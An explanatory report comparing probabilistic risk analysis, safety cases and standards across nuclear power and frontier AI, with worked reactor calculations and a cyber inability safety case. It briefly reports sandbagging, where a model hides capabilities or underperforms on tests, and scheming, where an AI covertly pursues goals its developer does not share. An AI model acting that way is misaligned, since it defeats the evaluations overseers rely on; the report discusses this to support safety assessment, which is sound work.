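# Choosing risk assessment methods for fast-changing technologies and for mature engineering industries

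## What is being compared, and what does it mean for a technology to change fast?

Risk assessment means estimating what harm a technology could cause and how likely that harm is. Nuclear power, aviation and other mature engineering industries rely on three main methods: probabilistic risk analysis, safety cases and standards. These methods developed around designs that stay much the same for years. Researchers and regulators now want to use them on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The abilities of these systems can change a good deal between one assessment and the next.

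The H.B. Robinson plant in South Carolina shows how long a reactor design can stay in service. Its single reactor received a 40-year license in 1970 and later a 20-year extension, according to the American Nuclear Society's *In quickest review, NRC approves 20-year renewal for Robinson*. In April 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) renewed the license again, allowing the plant to run through July 2050, for a working life of up to 80 years (NRC, 2026). Robinson is not unusual, since the NRC recently counted 18 such renewals in 15 months.

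The owner may alter the plant during those decades, but only within limits. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *Changes, tests, and experiments*, requires the owner to check each proposed change against the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the design and the accidents the owner has analyzed. The owner needs a license amendment before making the change if, for example, it would raise the frequency of a known accident more than minimally or make an accident of a different type possible. An owner who decides no amendment is needed must write down the reasons and keep them on file. The NRC (1997) described the rule as a threshold for when an owner needs prior approval, not for whether the change is safe.

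Anthropic, a US AI developer, released three versions of its most powerful publicly available model in five months of 2026. Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5.1 followed on September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the third version on November 9. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that scores on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI system completes real freelance projects to a professional's standard, rose from 17.9% to 41.3% between the last two versions. An assessor who started on Fable 5.1 the day it was released had ten weeks before Fable 5.2 came out. By comparison, the NRC's review of the Robinson nuclear plant,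 the fastest license renewal in the agency's history, ran on a 12-month timetable.

### Risk as an answer to three questions

Comparing methods across two such different technologies takes a definition of risk that fits both. The most useful one comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. The two engineering consultants held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answers form a list. Each line holds a scenario (s), its probability (p) and its consequence (x), and the risk is the whole list, or in their notation a set of triplets:

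R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

People often shorten this to "probability times consequence." Kaplan and Garrick thought this was misleading because multiplying makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent mishap. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of 10,000 deaths and a one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of one death both come to 0.01 expected deaths a year, yet few regulators would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to keep the list, or to use it to plot a curve showing the probability of at least a given amount of damage.

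They also distinguished probability from frequency. For them, a frequency is the result of repeated trials, while a probability expresses a state of knowledge. An analyst can therefore assign a probability to an accident that has never happened, and should revise it when the knowledge behind it changes. Finally, they separated risk from hazard, the source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it carries a large risk in a rowboat but a small one in a liner, because the liner acts as a safeguard.

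### The three methods

Probabilistic risk analysis (PRA) estimates how often accidents will happen by breaking them into chains of events and giving each event a probability. It directly addresses Kaplan and Garrick's three questions. Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford, notes that a quantitative analysis computes both the probability and the consequences of failure scenarios, whereas a qualitative one generally describes risk with adjectives such as "small". The landmark PRA was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, diagrams that connect individual failures to accidents.

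A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It gives a yes-or-no answer to whether there are good grounds for putting the system into service there. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, stress that someone writing a safety case looks for the minimum evidence that would credibly support the claim of safety, while a risk modeler tries to trace how harm could come about. A risk model's estimates can still serve as evidence in a safety case.

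A standard is an agreed written requirement for how people design, test or manage something. Inspectors can use it to check whether a developer has done what the industry or its regulator expects. Some standards set out a general process, as ISO 31000 does for risk management, and others cover a class of products, as ISO 14971 does for medical devices. Standards and regulations can also contain deterministic requirements, which a design must meet whatever the estimated probability of the event they guard against, such as a rule that no single failure may cause loss of life. Coverage of AI is thin. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that existing standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems with a limited range of tasks.

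### Five properties of change

The term "fast-changing" groups at least five distinct properties of a technology. They often occur together, but not always, and they cause problems for different parts of an assessment.

The design of an AI system changes more often than the number of model releases suggests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) points out that the boundary of frontier AI also shifts with tools, permissions and operating environments. A company that connects last year's model to its payment system has changed what is being assessed, even though the model is the same. Safeguards change too. Anthropic adjusted the biology safeguards between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to reduce false alarms.

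**How much operating experience carries over.** Operating experience is the record of a system's failures and failure-free use in service, and some of it remains relevant even after a large change. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in 2012 the St. Lucie plant in Florida raised the output of each of its two reactors from 853 to 1,002 megawatts, or about 17%. They were still the same pressurized water reactors, so much of their earlier record still applied. It is harder to say what carries over from one AI model to the next. Touzet and colleagues explain that developers do not assemble a model from parts that people designed. Training fits an enormous number of internal values to data, and nobody has a blueprint of the result. Safeguards raise a similar difficulty. According to Ziosi and colleagues, practitioners in established fields know the limits of their controls from long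 use, whereas some controls for frontier AI have no sustained record in service.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that older high-risk industries improved gradually by studying their accidents. Some potential AI harms could be irreversible or global, and an industry cannot learn this way from an accident if it does not recover.

Technologies differ in whether analysts can list their failure modes in advance. Jackson and colleagues write that classical probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) rests on the basic assumption that they can, and that this assumption fits nuclear and aerospace systems much better than AI systems in open-ended environments. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can list even the relevant events for frontier AI, and that probabilistic reasoning therefore loses much of its meaning.

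Kaplan and Garrick had already met a version of this objection. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study said that every list of scenarios is incomplete and that they would never trust the total. Kaplan and Garrick replied that the alternatives to building reactors have the same problem. They also proposed adding a category called "other" to the list and asking what evidence bears on its probability. At least one piece of evidence is always available, which is that nothing in the category has happened yet. This seems a good answer for reactors but a weaker one for AI, because ten weeks without an unlisted kind of accident, from a model that is about to be replaced, is very little evidence compared with decades of reactor service. For AI, "other" may then be the largest entry on the list, and any probability the analyst gives it will be mostly judgment.

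**Whether people adapt to exploit the system.** Attackers learn from their failures, which a mechanical part such as a valve cannot do. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an AI system that detects phishing, or fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords. An analyst who treats every attack as an independent draw from the same distribution will underestimate the risk, because attackers use what they learn in their first 100 attempts on the 101st. A frontier AI system may also respond to being tested. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists "sandbagging," in which a model conceals dangerous capabilities, among the ways that advanced AI could undermine risk management.

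**Technologies differ in whether their uses are bounded.** Power reactors produce heat to make electricity. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 for software engineering, financial analysis, scientific research, hardware design and robotics, and its customers will find other uses. This matters because a risk assessment normally starts from the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Ziosi and colleagues consider the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, particularly where a system's abilities depend on how people prompt it and what they connect it to.

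The table compares four technologies on these properties. The entries are rough judgments, not measurements.

| | Power reactor | Airliner | Self-driving car | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How often the design changes** | Rarely, under formal change control | Rarely in structure; parts and software more often, with approval | Often, through software updates | Every few months; tools and safeguards in between |
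| **Experience that carries over** | Most of it, including from similar plants | Most of it, across large fleets | Some, depending on what an update alters | Some for safeguards; little for new abilities |
| **Failure modes listable in advance** | Largely, with gaps | Largely, with gaps | Partly; roads produce rare situations | No complete list |
| **People adapt to exploit it** | Mainly saboteurs | Mainly saboteurs and hijackers | Hackers, and some other road users | Yes, continually |
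| **Bounded uses** | Yes | Yes | Yes: driving, in set places and conditions | No |

Frequent change is a smaller obstacle to risk assessment when a technology has limited uses and its harm is easy to count. A self-driving car's software may change as often as a frontier model does, but the car has one use, and an analyst can compare crashes per mile before and after an update. No single measure like this covers everything people do with a general-purpose model.

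### Failure and harmful capability

Accidents in reactors and airliners usually involve a failure, such as a pump stopping, a sensor giving a false reading, or an operator making a mistake. The older methods are used to identify such failures. In failure mode and effects analysis, for example, analysts go through a system part by part and consider how each part could fail and what would follow.

An AI model can do harm by failing, for instance by giving wrong advice, but also by working well. On its page for Fable 5.2, Anthropic warns that the model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity, biology and chemistry are advanced enough for people to misuse them in wide-reaching cyberattacks or to build bioweapons. Touzet and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of harm with terms from earlier work by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues. "Incompetence-based hazards" come from a system's limitations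 and failures, while "competence-based hazards" come from highly effective capabilities that lead to harm.

Making a pump more reliable makes a reactor safer, but making a model more reliable at finding software flaws helps attackers as well as the people who repair those flaws. Anthropic reports that scores on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, rose from 61.7% with Mythos 5.1 to 76.3% with Mythos 5.2. Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable, with safeguards that allow approved organizations to do security and biomedical work. A risk analyst would have to record this improvement in performance as a larger hazard.

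An increase in capability does not necessarily raise risk by the same amount. Touzet and colleagues insist that capabilities are sources of risk and that a capability score is only an input to a risk model, because it leaves out who the attackers are, what they target and how the harm would come about. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, greater capability is a greater hazard, and safeguards affect how much of that hazard becomes risk. Fable 5.2 has filters that send many queries about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models, so an attacker who wants its full ability needs a request that the filters miss. The older methods can treat a missed request as an ordinary failure, although its probability is unstable because attackers can learn. Mature safety engineering also covers more than broken parts. System-theoretic process analysis, for example, models a system as a set of control loops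 and also looks for hazards that arise from unsafe interactions and inadequate feedback.

### A difference of degree

Industries that change slowly also have surprises. In 1995 it emerged that refueling outages at Millstone Unit 1, a reactor in Connecticut, had been carried out in a way that fell outside the analysis and assumptions in the plant's safety report. The mismatch did not come from a new technology, and its discovery led people to question the whole system under which owners make changes without prior approval. A PRA or a safety case for a reactor can go out of date in the same way, when staff do something the analysts assumed they would not.

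Some elements of AI development are stable. Developers typically build frontier systems on a model that they train with large amounts of data and computing power, and some safeguards outlast the models they were made for. In June, Constellation Research reported that Fable 5 passed sensitive cybersecurity queries to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In November, the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.2 still sent flagged queries to Opus 4.8 in most of Anthropic's applications. An assessor who had studied that arrangement in the summer could reuse part of the work, including any test results for Opus 4.8. The assessor would need to re-estimate the consequences of the filter missing a query, because Fable 5.2 was more capable than Fable 5.

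## How does nuclear power estimate accident risk, and how accurate have the estimates been?

The main result of a nuclear PRA is the core damage frequency, stated per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). It is how often, on average, a reactor's fuel would overheat so badly that the radioactive material coming out of it could endanger the public if that material escaped the plant. Some PRAs also estimate how much radioactive material would leave the plant and how it would affect people nearby. Most of the dispute over accuracy concerns core damage, because it has happened often enough for people to compare the estimates with a record.

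### From a power failure to core damage

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) begins with a list of initiating events, the disturbances that could start an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, a fire or an earthquake. Losing outside power is one of the most important, because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down and most plants need electric pumps to remove it.

From each initiating event, analysts draw an event tree that splits at each safety system that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure, until every path ends in either a stable reactor or a damaged core. To estimate the probability of failure at each split, they draw a fault tree, which traces the system's failure back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Where several parts must all fail, analysts join the failures with an "and" gate and, if they are independent,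 multiply their probabilities. Where any one failure is enough, they use an "or" gate and add the probabilities, which is approximately correct when the probabilities are small.

Take an invented plant that loses outside power 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. It has two backup generators, either of which can run the pumps, and each fails 5% of the time. If both fail, the staff have a few hours to restore power, and they fail to do so in time on 10% of occasions. The event tree splits twice, once for the generators and once for the restoration of power. The fault tree for the first split has an "and" gate, since both generators must fail. If they fail independently, the core damage frequency from this path is:

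0.1 × (0.05 × 0.05) × 0.1 = 0.000025 a year

That is 2.5 in 100,000, or once in 40,000 years.

The generators may not fail independently, though. The same crew may have serviced both of them wrongly, or both may have taken fuel from the same contaminated tank. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A simple way to include it is to estimate what share of one generator's failures would also disable the other, a quantity known as the beta factor. Suppose it is 5%. The chance of a shared failure is then 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, and each generator has a 4.75% chance of failing by itself:

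0.1 × (0.0025 + 0.0475 × 0.0475) × 0.1 ≈ 0.000048 a year

Assuming that one failure in twenty has a shared cause nearly doubles the estimate, to about 4.8 in 100,000. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2022) uses beta factors, the share of failures with a common cause, from 2% to 20% in its reactor models. In the invented plant, that range would give estimates from 3.4 to 11.6 in 100,000.

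Common causes also limit the benefit of adding backup generators. If failures were independent, a third generator would cut the frequency to a twentieth of its former value. If 5% of failures disable all three machines, adding the third cuts the frequency by less than half. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, gives the extreme case of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where the tsunami of March 2011 disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about one in 100 billion.

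The 10% in the example represents how well people perform in an emergency, which is harder to measure than a generator's reliability. Ayoub and colleagues set such probabilities by considering how much time the operators have, how much stress they are under and whether they have a written procedure to follow. They allowed for operators doing something harmful as well as failing to do something necessary. Where they had no better information, they let the probability of an error vary by a factor of ten.

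A detailed industrial PRA repeats this work with hundreds of event trees, a few thousand fault trees and tens of thousands of basic events such as "pump fails to start," according to Ayoub and colleagues. The analysts add up the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage.

Analysts also report how uncertain they are about the total. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide written for the NRC, describes a plant whose core damage frequency has a 90% chance of lying between one in a million and one in 10,000. If the uncertainty follows the usual bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the middle value is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is 2.7 in 100,000 because the high values pull it up. The NRC compares the mean with its guidelines. Published ranges typically span a factor of ten or more, yet they tend to cover only uncertainty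 about inputs such as failure rates. They usually leave out the possibility that the model is wrong, as well as accidents that nobody thought to include.

### Why regulators turned to probabilities

When reactors were first regulated, nobody calculated how likely a disaster was. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, had designers pick a set of "credible" accidents and show that the plant could withstand them. Under this deterministic approach, engineers used their judgment to decide which accidents were credible.

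According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the NRC, the AEC's 1957 report WASH-740 gave alarming figures for the consequences of a worst-case accident but had no sound method for estimating its probability. When Congress asked for an update in 1964, reactors had grown larger, and the estimated consequences were worse. The AEC hired a contractor to put these consequences in context by estimating their probabilities. The contractor's estimates for a catastrophic accident ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion per year. AEC staff recognized that such low numbers came from mishandling common-cause failures, and the agency did not publish the update.

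Better methods were coming from aerospace, where engineers had used fault trees on the Minuteman missile. General Electric, which built reactors, lobbied for probabilistic methods in the late 1960s. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel, a critic of the AEC, asked to see the unpublished update. The AEC refused but promised a new study, and in 1972 AEC adviser Stephen Hanauer recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead it. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Hanauer wondered, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

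The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) took a team of more than 50 people three years. Its central estimate was about one core damage accident every 20,000 reactor-years. Bartel notes that this was more frequent than most experts had expected, although Rasmussen's team also found that most such accidents would do less harm than people feared. The team's more useful finding was that small leaks, human errors and common-cause failures could matter more than the sudden rupture of a large cooling pipe, which designers had concentrated on.

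The study met a hostile reception, largely because of how the AEC and the study team presented the numbers. In 1974 the AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. The executive summary included charts comparing reactor accidents with earthquakes, hurricanes and air crashes. Poker odds are known exactly, but the team had studied only two reactors and had little data for many of the inputs.

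In 1977 the NRC, which had taken over regulation from the AEC, appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the Reactor Safety Study. The group reported in September 1978 that the study's method was sound and that regulators should use it more. It also concluded that the study understated the uncertainty in its estimates, dealt poorly with fires, earthquakes and human error, and considered only reactors running at full power. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, said the study had not been adequately peer reviewed, and accepted that its absolute risk figures should not be used uncritically. Newspapers reported this as a rejection of the whole study, though the NRC had kept the method.

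Two months later, on March 28, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A cooling pump failed, the backup pumps did not work because of a maintenance error, and a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators, misled by their instruments, shut off pumps that the reactor needed. WASH-1400 had drawn attention to this kind of accident, a small loss of coolant made worse by human error, but it did not include this particular sequence. Bartel points out that its model of a similar reactor contained no path in which operators turned off the pumps after misreading a meter.

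The accident made PRA respectable as a way of finding weak points, and analysts began to fill the gaps that the Lewis group had listed. Owners of the Zion and Indian Point plants commissioned PRAs with detailed fire models. The NRC relied partly on the Indian Point study when it decided in 1985 to let that plant keep running. It later asked every owner to search its plant for vulnerabilities, and in 1990 it published a new study of five plants. In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC called for wider use of PRA alongside the deterministic rules, and by then the method was routine.

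### Predicted and observed accidents

According to Siu and colleagues, recent PRAs of American reactors put the core damage frequency between about 0.04 and 1 per 10,000 reactor-years, with an average near 0.5. After Fukushima, several researchers calculated an alternative figure by dividing the number of past accidents by the reactor-years of operation. Siu and colleagues collected results by Cochran, by Kaiser, and by Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence. Raju made his own count, and Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* gives one that runs to the end of 2021.

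| Estimate | Accidents counted | Accidents per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Cochran (2011) | 11, including early and experimental reactors; Fukushima as three | 8 |
| Visualizing Energy | 10; Fukushima as one | 5.3 |
| Raju, main count | 8, at commercial reactors only; Fukushima as three | 5.2 |
| Cochran (2012) | 6; Fukushima as three | 4 |
| Raju, alternative count | 6, at commercial reactors only; Fukushima as one | 3.9 |
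| Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence | 4: Chernobyl, and Fukushima as three | 2 |
| Kaiser | 3: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima as one | 2 |

All of these are 4 to 16 times the American PRA average. Much of the spread depends on how serious an accident has to be to be counted, and on whether Fukushima, where three reactors melted down, counts once or three times. Raju includes the melting of 50 kilograms of fuel at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969, a far smaller accident than Chernobyl. Raju also prefers to count Fukushima three times, because all three reactors contribute to the years of operation in the denominator. That is reasonable for computing a rate, but less suitable for judging whether the PRAs could be right and the accidents just bad luck, since one tsunami caused all three meltdowns and the usual statistics assume independent accidents.

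Those statistics rest on the Poisson distribution. If accidents occur independently at a rate λ, the probability of seeing n of them in T reactor-years is:

P(n) = (λT)ⁿ e^(−λT) / n!

By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had accumulated 15,247 reactor-years. At the American PRA average of 0.5 core damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents would be 0.76. The chance of three or more would be about 4%, and of six or more about one in 7,000. The world's reactors as a group have therefore almost certainly had a higher rate of core damage than current PRAs estimate for American reactors. The American record is much weaker evidence, because it contains only one accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years, and the chance of at least one was 17% even at the PRA average.

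Vendors estimate even lower risks for new designs. Raju quotes Areva's estimate of about one core damage accident in 1.4 million reactor-years for its European Pressurised Reactor, and Westinghouse's of one in 2 million for the AP1000. He calculates that such low rates are almost impossible to reconcile with the historical record.

Siu and colleagues object to the whole comparison because dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as interchangeable at all times, an assumption they consider plainly false. Plants differ in design, operation and site hazards. They have also changed, often because of the accidents being counted. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) list some of the changes in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*. The fire at Windscale in England in 1957 led designers to put several barriers between the fuel and the outside world. After Three Mile Island, owners built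 full-scale control room simulators and wrote new emergency instructions. Fukushima is pushing designers toward reactors that can shed their heat for long periods without mains or generator power. The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, also argues in *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* that lessons from accidents improve both existing plants and new designs.

Raju's own data partly support this reply. Five of the accidents on his list happened in the first 5,061 reactor-years, up to 1989, a rate of about 10 per 10,000 reactor-years. The next 10,186 reactor-years included only Fukushima, so the later rate is about 1 per 10,000 if Fukushima counts as one accident and 3 if it counts as three. Splitting the record just after an accident makes the second period look safer, and one event is very little evidence. Still, the later rate is about two to six times the American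 PRA average, a much smaller gap than the full record suggests.

Raju tested whether safety improvements over time could make the vendors' figures plausible. He let the accident rate fall exponentially as experience accumulated and still found that Areva's figure had about one chance in 100 billion of being right, even when he counted Fukushima as a single accident. However, he capped the total improvement since the first commercial reactors at a factor of 50. Areva's figure is about 550 times lower than the historical average, so the cap largely determines the result. The test shows that ordinary progress across the industry could not have brought the rate down to the vendors' level. It doesn't rule out that a particular new design is that much safer, though there is no operating record to show that it is.

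Wheatley and colleagues studied a wider class of events at nuclear facilities, counting any event that cost at least $20 million. The rate per reactor fell from the 1970s, dropped sharply around the time of Chernobyl in 1986, and has been roughly level since. The median cost also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterward, perhaps partly because owners reported more small events. Learning seems to have made accidents rarer without limiting how bad the worst could be. The largest accidents did not get smaller, and Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents in their database.

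Wheatley and colleagues report another explanation for the gap, from PRA specialists. Many PRAs cover only normal operation, or only accidents that start inside the plant, so the specialists argue that it is unfair to compare the PRAs' totals with a record that includes tsunamis. This defends the method but makes the numbers easy to misread, because a regulator or a member of the public who sees a core damage frequency will naturally take it to cover every way the core could be damaged.

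Risk estimates also depend heavily on who produces them. Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants "So Safe"?*, compared estimates of core damage frequency for pressurized water reactors of the same generation in Japan and the United States, counting only accidents that start inside the plant at full power. The Japanese PRAs gave an average of 0.025 per 10,000 reactor-years and the American ones 0.24, almost ten times as much. Extra emergency equipment fitted in Japan since Fukushima would account for roughly a factor of two. Lower failure rates in the Japanese data for items such as diesel generators probably also contribute, as do different modeling choices. Narukawa and colleagues conclude that a low figure is not a direct measure of how safe a plant is. If experienced analysts can differ by a factor of ten over similar reactors, a single estimate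 of core damage frequency is probably no more precise than that.

### Keeping the estimates current

Analysts update a PRA either by changing its structure, to add kinds of accident that earlier versions left out, or by changing its numbers.

Changes to the structure of risk models have often followed a surprise. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and set fire to foam sealant. The fire damaged more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety. WASH-1400, then nearly finished, covered the fire only briefly, and detailed fire models came later. Analysts had also mostly ignored periods when a reactor is shut down or at low power, but around 1990 a French study found that core damage can, in some conditions, be about as likely then as at full power. The fire and the study both revealed risks that existing reactors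 already had.

Updating the numbers is more routine, and it relies on pooling. Siu and colleagues reject the idea that whole plants are interchangeable, but they accept it as roughly true of components. A diesel generator in Ohio is much like one in Georgia, so analysts can combine the records of hundreds. The same goes for some initiating events. The American data that Ayoub and colleagues use put the loss of outside power at 0.031 times a year, with about as much evidence behind it as 54 losses in 1,750 reactor-years would provide. Suppose a plant then has one loss in ten years. Its own record suggests a rate of 0.1, but adding it to the pool gives:

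(54.5 + 1) / (1,750 + 10) ≈ 0.032 a year

The estimate barely changes, which is correct if the plant resembles the others. An analyst who knew that the local grid was unreliable would give the pooled data less weight. Replacing the invented rate in the earlier example with the pooled rate lowers the result from 4.8 to about 1.5 in 100,000.

Regulators revisit even long-established inputs to risk estimates. In February 2025, Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues reexamined the NRC's estimates of how often reactors lose their coolant (*Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates*). Since Fukushima, Japan has required reactor owners to carry out and publish a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) every five years.

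When an owner wants to change a plant, the formal review can use the PRA to compare the risk before and after. Under an NRC guide first issued in 1998, an increase in core damage frequency counts as small if it is below about one in a million per reactor-year. Suppose the owner of the invented plant wants to service its generators less often, which would raise each one's chance of failure from 5% to 6%. If the share of common-cause failures stayed the same, the core damage frequency would rise from 4.8 to 6.2 in 100,000 per reactor-year. That increase is about 15 times the threshold, so the owner would find the change hard to justify.

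Such a comparison can be more reliable than either total. If the analysts have overlooked a type of fire that adds 3 in 100,000, both totals are too low by that amount, but the difference between them is still right, provided the change does not affect how the plant copes with fire. This is a large part of why the system works for small changes. Most of the model stays the same, the old data still apply, and the analyst knows which numbers to revise. This is true even of a large increase in a reactor's output, which leaves more heat to remove after a shutdown and so less time to restore power. The analyst can raise the 10% accordingly. A change that introduced a new way of failing would need a new branch in the tree, and there might be no data for it.

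Decades of operating similar reactors have also produced a record of near misses. In precursor analysis, an analyst takes a real incident, finds its place in the event tree and calculates the probability that it would have led to core damage. Suppose the invented plant loses outside power and the first generator fails to start, but the second one works. The chance that the second would also have failed, and that nobody would have restored power in time, was about 1%. Regulators can add up such probabilities across a fleet to get another estimate of core damage frequency without waiting for meltdowns.

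Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), which reviews a history of nuclear risk by the NRC's historian Thomas Wellock, describes an alarming incident one night in June 1985 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Twelve pieces of equipment malfunctioned, some from a common cause, and a relief valve stuck open, as one had at Three Mile Island. Two operators ran to the basement to restart the pumps by hand. The core survived, and analysts gained evidence about a dozen failures and about how people behave under pressure.

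New technologies lack historical data, which Touzet and colleagues name as one of the main sources of uncertainty about AI. Even if a new kind of machine runs for a year without an accident, its true rate could still be as high as three accidents a year, since a machine with that rate would have a 5% chance of running for a year without one. Reactor engineers were in much the same position in the 1950s. WASH-740 asked experts for the probability of a major accident, and some refused to give a number because they thought it would encourage the belief that the probability could be known.

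## How does a safety case work, and what happens to it when the system changes?

Engineers who lack a long accident record can still use a system's design, its test results and the limits on its use to argue that it is safe. A safety case sets out that argument so that other people can check each step. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale fire. British regulators were then starting to set goals and let developers and operators decide how to meet them, rather than check whether operators had followed prescribed rules. They made this change partly because written rules can fall behind a fast-changing industry.

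Other British industries took up safety cases after disasters of their own. The railways adopted them after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988, and offshore oil and gas did after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. High-rise housing was the most recent, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

### The parts of a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, scope, arguments and evidence. The objective is the top claim, for instance that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in 10 million a year. The scope specifies which version of the system the claim covers, who can use it, with which safeguards and for how long. The argument breaks the top claim into smaller claims that together imply it, until each one is specific enough to check.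 The evidence for these smaller claims may be test results, expert judgment, company records or the output of a numerical risk model. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds its arguments mainly from decomposition and substitution. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, assuming that the parts cover the whole. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. For example, a developer might replace "the model cannot find flaws in real software" with "the model fails our test of finding flaws." This substitution is sound only if the test resembles the real task. Writers of safety cases also record "defeaters," which are specific reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

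A decomposition can set a numerical risk limit for each branch. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, describe a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm, such as any death, over the next three months. The case allows half of that risk, 1 in 20,000, for harm that involves human malice. It allows 1 in 40,000 each for honest mistakes and for "scheming," in which the AI covertly pursues goals the company does not share. These limits add up to the total only if each possible accident belongs to exactly one branch, and Barrett and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested this rule on accidents with mixed causes.

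### Arguing that a model cannot help with a serious cyberattack

The simplest safety case for an AI model is an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues developed one for cyberattacks. Their top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They did not include a numerical limit in the claim because they did not think anyone could reliably test a model against one.

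The safety case first splits cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. A developer cannot test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks it relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline.

For conventional attacks, the developer describes scenarios that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. The developer then focuses on the easiest scenario that would still do unacceptable harm, reasoning that a model unable to help with that one is unlikely to help with harder ones. In the example, a person with some technical knowledge but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person's skills to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

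Nobody can test that claim on a real power grid, so the developer uses two sets of "capture the flag" challenges instead. In these exercises, the participant must break into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. One set tests the ability to find flaws, and the other tests the ability to exploit them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each set has 50 challenges. With only an internet search, non-experts solve 5 on average and apprentices solve 20. The developer sets the limit at 15 to leave room for error. Non-experts working with the model solve 8 of the first set and 6 of the second. The model running by itself as an agent, with software tools, solves 10 and 7. All four scores are below 15, so the evidence supports the claim about infrastructure attacks. If the other scenarios also pass and the arrangements for novel attacks are adequate, the top claim follows.

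The scores support that conclusion only if at least six assumptions hold:

- The developer picked the right scenarios. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the developer may not know of an easier one.
- The challenges resemble real attacks. A developer under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly.
- The limit matches real skill levels. Volunteers in an experiment may not try as hard as criminals.
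- The testing setups cover the ways attackers would use the model, such as chatting with it or building an agent around it.
- The testers drew out the model's full ability with good prompts, tools and extra training. A hostile state might do better, for example with a private database of software flaws.
- The model did not sandbag, or deliberately underperform. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the day were very unlikely to be able to do this.

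Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false, but suggest that future versions could assign probabilities. If a developer is 95% confident in each of the six assumptions and they are independent, the chance that all six hold is:

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

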